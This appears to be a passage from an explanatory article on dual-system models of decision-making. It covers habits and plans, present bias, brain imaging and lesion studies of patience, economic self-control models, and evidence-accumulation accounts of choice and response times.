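Much of the human evidence for separate habits and plans depends on the two-step task, but later work has questioned what it measures. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported in 2020 that people who received more detailed instructions made mostly model-based choices, with little sign of model-free learning. They also showed that someone who plans with a mistaken idea of the task can appear to mix model-based and model-free learning. The weight of 0.39 in the original experiment may therefore reflect some confusion about the task as well as habit.

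A sophisticated habit can also be mistaken for a plan, as Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan pointed out in 2015. After enough practice, a player could learn the rule "after a win in Y, choose B" and follow it without thinking ahead. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that planning hardly increased the winnings in the original version, so players may also have little reason to plan. A low weight could then mean that a player saw no point in the effort.

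Some researchers had proposed that people only appear to use model-free learning because they plan which sequence of actions to start, then carry it out as a unit. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) reports two experiments designed to separate these explanations, which found evidence that people use both model-free learning and planned action sequences. The rat experiments are also unaffected by these criticisms, because they used devaluation and brain damage. The evidence that habits and plans are distinct is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of how much a person uses each.

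### Uses in machines

Engineers have borrowed the arrangement for robots. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Brain-Inspired Multi-Pathway Motion Decision-Making for Obstacle Avoidance of Humanoid Arms*, gave a simulated robot arm two pathways. The slow one searches a tree of possible movements, and the fast one, modelled on the striatum, uses a policy learned by model-free reinforcement learning. A third network, modelled on the amygdala, arbitrates between them, using information about the arm and nearby obstacles to set how much each pathway contributes. The simulated arm avoided obstacles more often than it did with existing methods.

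Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, divides the brain differently, according to an essay in Asterisk. He proposes that a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum, acquires its knowledge during life, while a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate reactions and rewards. Circuits he calls Thought Assessors learn to predict those reactions from learned ideas, which is how an abstract concept such as professional respect could come to trigger shame. In his scheme, habits and plans both belong to the learning subsystem. If future AI systems have a similar structure, as Byrnes expects, their designers would have to choose innate rewards that lead to concern for others. The details of his theory remain largely untested.

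## Reward now or later, and models of choice with two systems

The two-system hypothesis predicts that, in a choice between a small reward now and a larger one later, the amygdala should favour the immediate reward and the dlPFC should favour waiting. The prediction about the dlPFC has fairly good support, since disrupting the lateral prefrontal cortex makes people less patient. But damage to the BLA also makes rats less patient, when the hypothesis predicts the opposite. Economists have also built precise models in which two systems share control of such choices, and some of these models predict exactly the same choices as a model with a single valuation.

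### Present bias

Many people would take $20 today over $22 next week. Offered $20 in ten weeks or $22 in eleven, the same people often prefer the $22, although the extra wait is a week in both cases. Economists call this present bias, and the economist David Laibson popularised a formula for it in the 1990s:

$$U = u_0 + \beta \sum_{t \geq 1} \delta^t u_t$$

Here u₀ is the value of whatever arrives now, and uₜ is the value of whatever arrives t weeks later. The factor δ reduces the value of a reward by the same proportion for each week of delay. The factor β applies once, to everything that is not immediate. With β = 0.8 and δ = 0.99, the two choices come out differently:

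| Choice | Value of the $20 | Value of the $22 |
|---|---|---|
| Today or next week | 20 | 0.8 × 0.99 × 22 = 17.4 |
| In ten weeks or in eleven | 0.8 × 0.99¹⁰ × 20 = 14.5 | 0.8 × 0.99¹¹ × 22 = 15.8 |

Someone with these values plans to wait for the $22, then changes their mind when the tenth week arrives and the $20 becomes immediate. Without β, a person could not reverse their choice, and δ would have to be below 0.91 for anyone to take $20 now over $22 a week later. At that rate, $100 in a year would be worth less than a dollar today.

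It is tempting to read β as the mark of an impulsive system and δ as the mark of a patient one. But a single curve can produce the same reversal. Psychologists often describe the value of a delayed reward as

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

where A is the amount, D is the delay and k measures impatience. The curve has the same shape as the one for giving less to socially distant people. If k is 0.2 a week, $22 next week is worth 18.3, which is less than $20 today. In the later pair, the $20 is worth 6.7 and the $22 is worth 6.9, so the person would rather wait.

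### One value signal or two?

In 2004, Samuel McClure, Laibson and their colleagues looked for β and δ in the brain. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* describes this as the first study to scan people while they made such choices. Fourteen people chose between amounts from $5 to $40, available between the same day and six weeks later, and actually received one of the amounts they chose.

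As McClure and colleagues expected, reward regions were more active when a choice included money today than when both rewards were delayed. These regions were the ventral striatum, the medial orbitofrontal and medial prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate cortex and part of the hippocampus. The lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were about equally active whether or not the choice included money today, and more active when the choice was difficult. When people could have money today but chose to wait, the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were more active than the reward regions. The researchers matched β to the reward regions and δ to the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex.

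The amygdala was not among the β regions, so even this result supported a somewhat different pair of systems from the one in the two-system hypothesis. The lateral regions were also only loosely linked to δ, because a region that is active in every choice, and more active in hard ones, may be comparing the options without giving special weight to the future.

Kable and Glimcher (2007), in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice*, offered a simpler explanation. In their experiment, the immediate reward was always $20, and only the delayed reward changed. Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with how much each person valued the delayed reward, as inferred from their choices. A region that tracked only the value of immediate rewards should have responded in much the same way throughout. These are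 largely the regions that McClure and colleagues had matched to β, and they may have been more active for money today because people value it more.

Later work mostly supports Kable and Glimcher. *Charting the brain networks of impulsivity*, a meta-analysis, found that impulsive choices and the value of options both activated the vmPFC, the ventral striatum and the anterior cingulate cortex. Only the left frontal pole was specific to impulsive choices. No region was consistently more active when people chose to wait, which is a difficulty for any theory that locates patience in a particular brain region. *Separate Neural Networks for Gains and Losses in Intertemporal Choice* also found that the medial reward regions respond to both immediate and delayed gains. It still describes two systems, because its connectivity model suggested that the dlPFC adjusts the response of the reward regions.

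In one human study, the amygdala behaved more as the two-system hypothesis predicts. In *Delay discounting without decision-making*, people classified rewards by when they would arrive, without choosing between them. The amygdala and medial prefrontal cortex responded to whether a reward was immediate, but did not distinguish a delay of 10 days from one of 100. This resembles β, which distinguishes only between now and later. But the participants had no reason to care how long the delay was, and the paper acknowledges that they may have ignored it. People can also find immediate rewards more noticeable without preferring them.

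### Disrupting the prefrontal cortex

The best evidence that the lateral prefrontal cortex supports patience comes from magnetic stimulation. In 2010, Bernd Figner and his colleagues used it to disrupt this region on the left side of the brain, and people more often chose immediate rewards over larger delayed ones. Disrupting the right side had no such effect. Stimulation did not change choices between two delayed rewards or people's ratings of how attractive the rewards were.

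This pattern fits two-system models fairly well. The region seems to matter when a reward is available immediately, and it seems to help people act on their valuation. Knoch's participants likewise accepted more unfair offers after stimulation but still rated them as unfair. However, their behaviour changed after stimulation of the right dlPFC, as did planning in the two-step task. A general role in self-control would not easily explain why patience depends on the left dlPFC while planning and the response to unfair offers depend on the right.

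Hare, Hakimi and Rangel (2014), in *Activity in dlPFC and its effective connectivity to vmPFC*, found in brain scans that part of the left dlPFC was more active when people chose a delayed reward, even after allowing for how much they valued it. This area's influence on the vmPFC was related to how steeply people discounted the future. These findings suggest that the dlPFC might change the weight that delayed rewards receive in a common valuation, so there is no separate impulsive choice for it to block. This account makes it harder to explain why the ratings in Figner's experiment stayed the same, unless the dlPFC makes this adjustment only when people have to choose.

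Other regions also contribute to patience. *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* reports that disrupting the area where the right temporal lobe meets the parietal lobe also affected people's patience. The paper attributes this to the area's role in helping people concentrate on their own future. People might therefore become impatient because they picture next month poorly, even if their impulses are no stronger than anyone else's.

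### Patience and the BLA

In 2004, Catharine Winstanley and her colleagues found that damage to the basolateral amygdala (BLA) made rats less willing to wait for a larger reward. The rats chose between one lever that gave a small amount of food at once and another that gave more food after a delay. If the amygdala produced impatience, the damage should have made them more willing to wait. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex did have that effect, although researchers often assign that region to the controlling system.

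*Is there an inhibitory-response-control system in the rat?*, a review, sets this result beside other lesion studies:

| Damaged region | Effect on choosing the larger, later reward |
|---|---|
| BLA | Less often |
| Core of the nucleus accumbens (part of the ventral striatum) | Less often |
| Hippocampus (extensive damage) | Less often |
| Prelimbic and infralimbic cortex, or anterior cingulate cortex | No clear effect |

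Rats with damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens became impatient, but they still preferred the larger reward when neither reward was delayed, so they could tell the difference in size. Their impatience is also a problem for McClure's version of the theory, which makes the ventral striatum part of the impatient system, because damage there should then make rats more patient. The lack of an effect from damage to the medial prefrontal cortex is weaker evidence about the human dlPFC, because rats may have no close equivalent of it.

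A plausible explanation for the BLA result is that an animal must keep a reward in mind to wait for it. The devaluation experiments showed that the BLA helps animals track the value of a particular outcome. Without that information, a delayed reward might motivate them less. A general inability to adjust is a less likely explanation. The delay in this task usually grows during the session, so an inflexible rat would keep choosing the large reward and appear more patient.

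However, silencing the BLA can also make rats act as if the future matters more to them. Liley, Gabriel and Simon (2022), in *Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex and Basolateral Amygdala Regulate Sensitivity to Delayed Punishment*, gave rats a choice between one food pellet and three pellets followed by a mild shock. Normal rats avoided the three pellets when the shock came at once but chose them more often when it came up to 16 seconds later, which means they discounted the future punishment. When the researchers silenced the BLA, the rats chose the three pellets with a delayed shock less often.

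This happened only when the delay grew longer during the session. Silencing the BLA had no effect when the session began without shocks and the delay then became shorter. The rats may therefore have had trouble returning to an option that had recently been dangerous. This would resemble the escape experiments, in which rats with a silenced BLA were slow to switch from freezing to running. It would also mean that their apparent concern for the future had little to do with time.

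### The price of self-control

Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2007), in *The Heat of the Moment*, proposed a model that treats self-control as something a person pays for. An affective system, driven by emotions and urges, has a favourite option. A deliberative system makes the final choice, but moving away from that favourite takes effort. The value of choosing option x is

$$V(x) = U(x) - h\,[M(x^*) - M(x)]$$

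U(x) is how good option x is according to deliberation, and M(x) is how strongly the affective system favours it. x* is the option that the affective system favours most, and h is the penalty for each unit of departure from it.

Suppose cake is worth 10 to the affective system and 3 to deliberation, while fruit is worth 4 and 6. Choosing cake costs no effort, so its value is 3. Choosing fruit means giving up 6 units of affective value, so

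$$V(\text{fruit}) = 6 - h(10 - 4) = 6 - 6h$$

A person chooses fruit only if h is below 0.5. A rested person with h = 0.3 values the fruit at 4.2 and chooses it. If a demanding mental task raises h to 0.7, that value falls to 1.8 and the same person chooses the cake, even though neither dessert has become more or less attractive. In a 1999 experiment, Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin found that people who were memorising a seven-digit number chose chocolate cake over fruit salad more often than people who were memorising two digits.

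Present bias follows from the same model. Let deliberation discount the future only by δ, and let the affective system care only about the present. Immediate rewards then count 1 + h times, once for deliberation and h times for affect, while delayed rewards count once. Dividing everything by 1 + h gives the formula for present bias, with

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + h}$$

A cost of 0.25 therefore produces the β of 0.8 in the earlier example, and raising the cost to 0.5 lowers β to 0.67. Bhatia, O'Donoghue and Loewenstein (2015), in *Modeling the interplay between affect and deliberation*, later applied their version of the model to risk and generosity as well as delay.

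The term for the affective favourite is the same whichever option the person picks, so it cancels out, and the person always chooses the option with the highest U + hM. A single process could also calculate this weighted sum. An experimenter who sees only the choices therefore cannot tell whether deliberation takes effort to overrule affect or whether one valuation gives weight h to immediate pleasure. The two-system reading gains support only if researchers can change h without changing the options.

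Mental load is the obvious way to do this, although a person who is busy remembering digits may also compare the desserts less carefully. Willpower may also run down with use, and Ozdenoren, Salant and Silverman (2012) built an economic model around that idea. But when 23 laboratories repeated one of the standard willpower experiments in 2016, they found an average effect close to zero.

Emotional arousal should favour the affective option by strengthening M. In *Effect of emotional arousal on inter-temporal decision-making*, Sohn, Kim and colleagues (2015) showed 20 men erotic, gruesome or neutral pictures before they chose between smaller sums of money sooner and larger sums later. The men were slightly less patient after erotic or gruesome pictures. At the average discount rates, they valued 20,000 Korean won in 90 days at about 15,100 won today after neutral pictures and about 14,000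 after arousing ones.

The scans only partly fit the theory. The dlPFC was less active after gruesome pictures than after neutral ones, but the researchers detected no such drop after erotic pictures, even though the men became impatient after both. The researchers used a lenient statistical threshold. Their neutral pictures were scrambled swirls of colour, so any recognisable scene might have distracted the men.

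### Other ways to combine two systems

In Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's 2004 model of addiction, the two systems control behaviour at different times. In a "cold" state, a person considers all the consequences of an action. A cue such as the smell of smoke can trigger a "hot" state, in which the person takes the drug regardless of their preferences. They therefore have to exercise self-control in advance. If a former smoker values a party at 5 and a relapse at minus 20, they should stay at home when the chance of a relapse is above 25 per cent. The model explains why people give things up to avoid temptation, which would make little sense if they could rely on resisting it.

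Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's 2006 model is closer to Loewenstein and O'Donoghue's. It has a series of short-run selves that care only about the present and a patient long-run self that can change what they do at a cost. The model is easier to distinguish from a single valuation if the cost rises more steeply than the temptation. Suppose the cost is 0.05 times the square of the affective value given up. With only cake and fruit on the menu, fruit is worth 6 – 0.05 × 36 = 4.2, more than cake's 3.

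Suppose the menu also includes an ice-cream sundae, worth 14 to the affective system and nothing to deliberation. Choosing fruit now means giving up 10 affective units, so its value falls to 1. Choosing cake means giving up only 4, so it is worth 2.2. Adding the sundae therefore makes the person switch from fruit to cake, even though they do not order the sundae. A process that gives each dessert a fixed value could not produce this switch, because the sundae would not change the values of fruit and cake.

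Kanchan Mukherjee's 2010 model of how people value gambles averages two valuations. The deliberative valuation multiplies each outcome by its probability. The affective valuation gives every possible outcome equal weight, and rises less with each extra pound. For example, if affective value is the square root of the amount, a ticket with a 1 per cent chance of winning £100 has a deliberative value of 1 and an affective value of 5 (half of 10). The average is 3, the same as for £4 in cash (the average of 4 and 2), so a person might pay £4 for a ticket worth £1 on average. Doubling the chance of winning would raise the average only to 3.5.

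In *Risk as Challenge*, Shye and Haber (2019) object to Mukherjee's two systems working in parallel and propose that they work in sequence. An automatic process first favours the surer option, and an analytic one then confirms or changes that preference. They combined the amounts and probabilities into an index of how hard it is to abandon the surer option. Across 44 choices by 126 people, the index correlated at about –0.92 with the number of people who chose the bolder option. The fit is impressive, but the index is a single number calculated from all the information at once, so it provides no direct evidence that one process came before the other.

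### A noisy chooser and a rational one

Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, ask whether a model with two systems makes predictions that simpler models do not. In their model, deliberation controls a choice with probability α and always picks the best option. Otherwise, an automatic process picks at random, with more attractive options having a better chance. The probability of choosing option x from menu S is

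$$P(x, S) = (1 - \alpha)\frac{w(x)}{\sum_{y \in S} w(y)} + \alpha \cdot 1[x \text{ is best in } S]$$

where w is how attractive an option is to the automatic process, and the last term is α for the best option and zero for all the others.

One prediction is that choices can go round in a circle. Suppose deliberation ranks salad above a sandwich and a sandwich above cake, while their automatic attractions are 1, 2 and 4. With α = 0.3, the probabilities are

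$$P(\text{salad over sandwich}) = 0.3 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.53$$

$$P(\text{sandwich over cake}) = 0.3 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{2}{6} = 0.53$$

$$P(\text{salad over cake}) = 0.3 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{1}{5} = 0.44$$

This person usually prefers salad to a sandwich and a sandwich to cake, but usually takes cake over salad. The automatic pull of cake is strong enough to decide the choice only when the alternative is salad, the least tempting of the three. A single scale of value with random noise cannot produce this cycle of preferences.

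The model also predicts that the best option keeps a minimum share of choices. This person will order the salad at least 30 per cent of the time, however many desserts a café adds to its menu. In a purely automatic model, the salad's share would shrink towards zero as desserts were added.

Masatlioglu and Vu fitted the model to an experiment on delayed rewards by Peter Roelofsma and Daniel Read, and it outperformed several standard models of choice, including two versions of the common logit model. This shows that a simple two-part model can be useful, but not that the parts are two systems in the brain. Masatlioglu and Vu point out that the same formula would describe someone who sometimes remembers which option is best and otherwise guesses. A single process that compares the options one feature at a time can also produce circular choices, for instance by ignoring small differences in delay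 but not large ones.

### One process that gathers evidence

Quinlan and Cohen's single-process explanation of moral dilemmas is an evidence-accumulation model, in which a person chooses when a running total of noisy evidence reaches a threshold. In the simplest version, the total starts at zero, moves towards option A at an average rate v, and ends the decision when it reaches +θ for A or –θ for B. The rate v is larger when the person prefers A more strongly. With a standard amount of noise, the probability of choosing A and the average decision time are

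$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2v\theta}} \qquad T = \frac{\theta}{v}\tanh(v\theta)$$

| Strength of preference (v) | Threshold (θ) | Chooses A | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 60% | 3.9 seconds |
| 1 | 2 | 98% | 1.9 seconds |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.8 seconds |

In the first two rows, the same process makes easy choices faster and more consistently than hard ones. The third row describes someone in a hurry, who settles for less evidence and picks the less preferred option 12 per cent of the time instead of 2 per cent. Time pressure can therefore change what people choose without involving a second system.

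The model can also include an initial bias. If the total starts closer to one option's threshold, the person will choose that option more often and more quickly, so a single process can appear to have a fast default.

*Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions* applies such models to choices between sooner and later rewards. People might compare the overall value of each option, or compare amount with amount and delay with delay. Under the assumption that people compared overall values, activity in the striatum reflected how strongly they preferred one option to the other. This fits Kable and Glimcher's finding of a common value signal, and the way people compare options may also differ from person to person.

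### Fast choices may only be easy

Researchers have often taken a fast choice to be an automatic one. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) warn against this reverse inference in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*. An automatic process should be fast, but a choice can also be fast because one option is clearly better.

Krajbich and colleagues examined data from 41 people who had each made 216 choices between $25 now and a larger amount later. People chose the $25 about half the time, and took about as long to choose it as to choose the later amount. The researchers then kept only the 140 choices in which the $25 should look most attractive to a typical person. In this subset, people took 1,152 ms to choose the immediate reward and 1,257 ms to choose the delayed one (p = 0.03). A researcher who had run only those trials might have concluded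 from this difference that impatience is automatic.

The difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for how strongly each person preferred one option to the other (p = 0.81). People were slow when they made a choice that was unusual for them, as when an impatient person chose to wait or a patient person took the earlier reward. They probably made these choices because the options were close in value.

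The researchers also showed they could reverse the effect. They gave 175 people a version of the group-contribution game that Rand, Greene and Nowak had used to argue that cooperation is intuitive. Each unit a person contributed earned every member of the group, including the contributor, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 units, so the contributor's net loss was 0.7, 0.5 or 0.1 units.

| Return to each member | Average contribution | Faster half of people | Slower half |
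|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

Selfishness looks intuitive in the first row and generosity in the last, while the difference in the middle row was not significant. If generous impulses were always faster than selfish calculations, the quicker half should have given more in every row.

The review *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* also relays the caution that one choice can be faster than another and still be slow enough for deliberation. Krajbich's participants took more than a second to make even their quicker choices, many times longer than the amygdala needs to respond to a frightened face.

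Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016), in a commentary on *Rethinking fast and slow*, agree that it is a mistake to label an answer intuitive because it is fast, but reply that many dual-process theories don't depend on doing so. Some, like De Neys's, propose that conflict between two initial answers causes deliberation. Pennycook and colleagues cite a problem in which a man comes from a group of 995 nurses and five doctors, but his description fits a doctor. People who answer "doctor" take about five seconds longer than they do when the numbers and the description point to the same answer. They seem to notice the conflict even though they follow the stereotype.

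An accumulation model can explain that delay, because conflicting evidence takes longer to settle. Pennycook and colleagues think a second result is harder for the model to explain. Making the numbers less extreme, such as 700 to 300, reduces the delay for people who follow the stereotype but does not change the time for people who follow the numbers. They argue that people who follow the numbers spend most of that time overriding the stereotype, which is equally strong in both versions. This is a reasonable argument for two processes in reasoning, but it applies less easily to choices about delayed rewards, where there is no correct answer and no stereotype to override.

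### Evidence in the dlPFC

If choices depend on a running total of evidence, some part of the brain should keep that total. Shevlin, Gwinn and colleagues (2026), in *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex*, looked for it by slowing decisions enough for fMRI to track them. Twenty people chose between two lotteries of snack foods. Every four to eight seconds, they saw one food drawn from each lottery. They could watch as many draws as they liked before choosing, and watched about six on average. The researchers knew how much each person liked every food, so they could separate the value of the current draw from the total so far.

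Activity in the dlPFC rose with one lottery's accumulated lead over the other and did not follow the current draw. The pre-supplementary motor area, which helps prepare actions, showed the same pattern. But accumulated evidence normally grows over time, so a region that merely became more active during a long decision could seem to accumulate it.

Shevlin and colleagues used eye movements to distinguish between these possibilities. People tend to choose what they look at longer, and accumulation models explain this by giving more weight to whatever a person is looking at. Suppose the food on the left is worth 7 and the food on the right is worth 3. Someone who looks left 70 per cent of the time gathers 0.7 × 7 − 0.3 × 3 = 4 units of evidence for the left. Someone who looks left 30 per cent of the time gathers 0.3 × 7 − 0.7 × 3 = 0. Activity in a region that tracks the total should reflect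 this difference, while activity in a region that responds only to passing time should not.

The pre-supplementary motor area passed this test in every analysis. The dlPFC failed it in the main analysis, which assumed that people ignore whatever they are not looking at, but passed when the researchers estimated how much each person discounted the food they were not looking at (p < 0.001), and again when recent draws were allowed to count for more (p = 0.003). So dlPFC activity probably tracks evidence weighted by gaze, but this conclusion depends on which analysis is used and is based on only 20 people.

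The two-system hypothesis does not predict that the dlPFC would keep a running total that grows when someone happens to look at a tasty snack. Such a total suggests that the region helps to combine influences on a choice, including ones that have little to do with reason. Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues (2020), in *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, found that attention strengthens whatever evidence serves a person's current goal, so the same process could presumably work whether the person wants to diet or to indulge.

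A two-system theorist could fairly reply that the snack task was about as deliberative as a choice of food can be, since it took most of a minute and required people to remember earlier draws. The dlPFC's involvement in that task is little evidence of what happens in the brain when someone grabs a biscuit. Shevlin and colleagues also did not test whether the amygdala contributed to the total.

### Telling one process from two

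Both kinds of model can reproduce average choices and response times, so these averages are poor evidence for either. A better test compares fast and slow choices between the same two options. Suppose an automatic process picks cake over salad 80 per cent of the time and is always quicker than deliberation, which always picks salad. The fastest choices will then be mostly cake and the slowest will all be salad. In the simplest accumulation model, the proportion of cake choices is the same at every speed.

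An initial leaning towards cake would also make fast choices favour cake. But that leaning exists before the person sees the menu, so it should be equally strong for stale and fresh cake. If fast choices favour cake more strongly when the particular cake is more tempting, an initial leaning cannot fully explain them.

Hand movements can reveal changes in a decision before it is complete. O'Hora, Carey and colleagues (2016), in *Decisions in Motion*, recorded mouse movements as more than 600 visitors to an exhibition in Dublin chose between sums of money at different delays. The movements reflected how the visitors valued the delayed rewards. If people correct an automatic preference for the immediate reward, the cursor should often head for that reward and then turn sharply towards the later one. If they weigh the options in a single process, it should usually drift towards the chosen option,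 more slowly when the options are close in value. Researchers need to examine individual movements, because an average of some sharp turns and some direct paths looks like a gentle curve.

In 2015, Nicolette Sullivan and her colleagues used computer-mouse movements to study choices between foods, and found that taste began to influence the path about 200 ms before healthiness did. Even a sharp turn might therefore come from a single process, which starts towards the cake because information about taste arrives first, then changes direction when information about health is added to the same total. This would feel much like an impulse followed by self-control.

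Disrupting each region could help show whether choices depend on two systems or on a single total to which both regions contribute. If there are two systems, disrupting the dlPFC should make only slow choices less patient, and losing the amygdala should change only fast ones. If there is a single total, damage to either region should alter all choices made after that region's information starts to arrive. Results from rats with BLA damage are already evidence against the idea that the amygdala only adds impatience, but researchers would need response times from people with such damage to learn when during a choice the amygdala's contribution matters.
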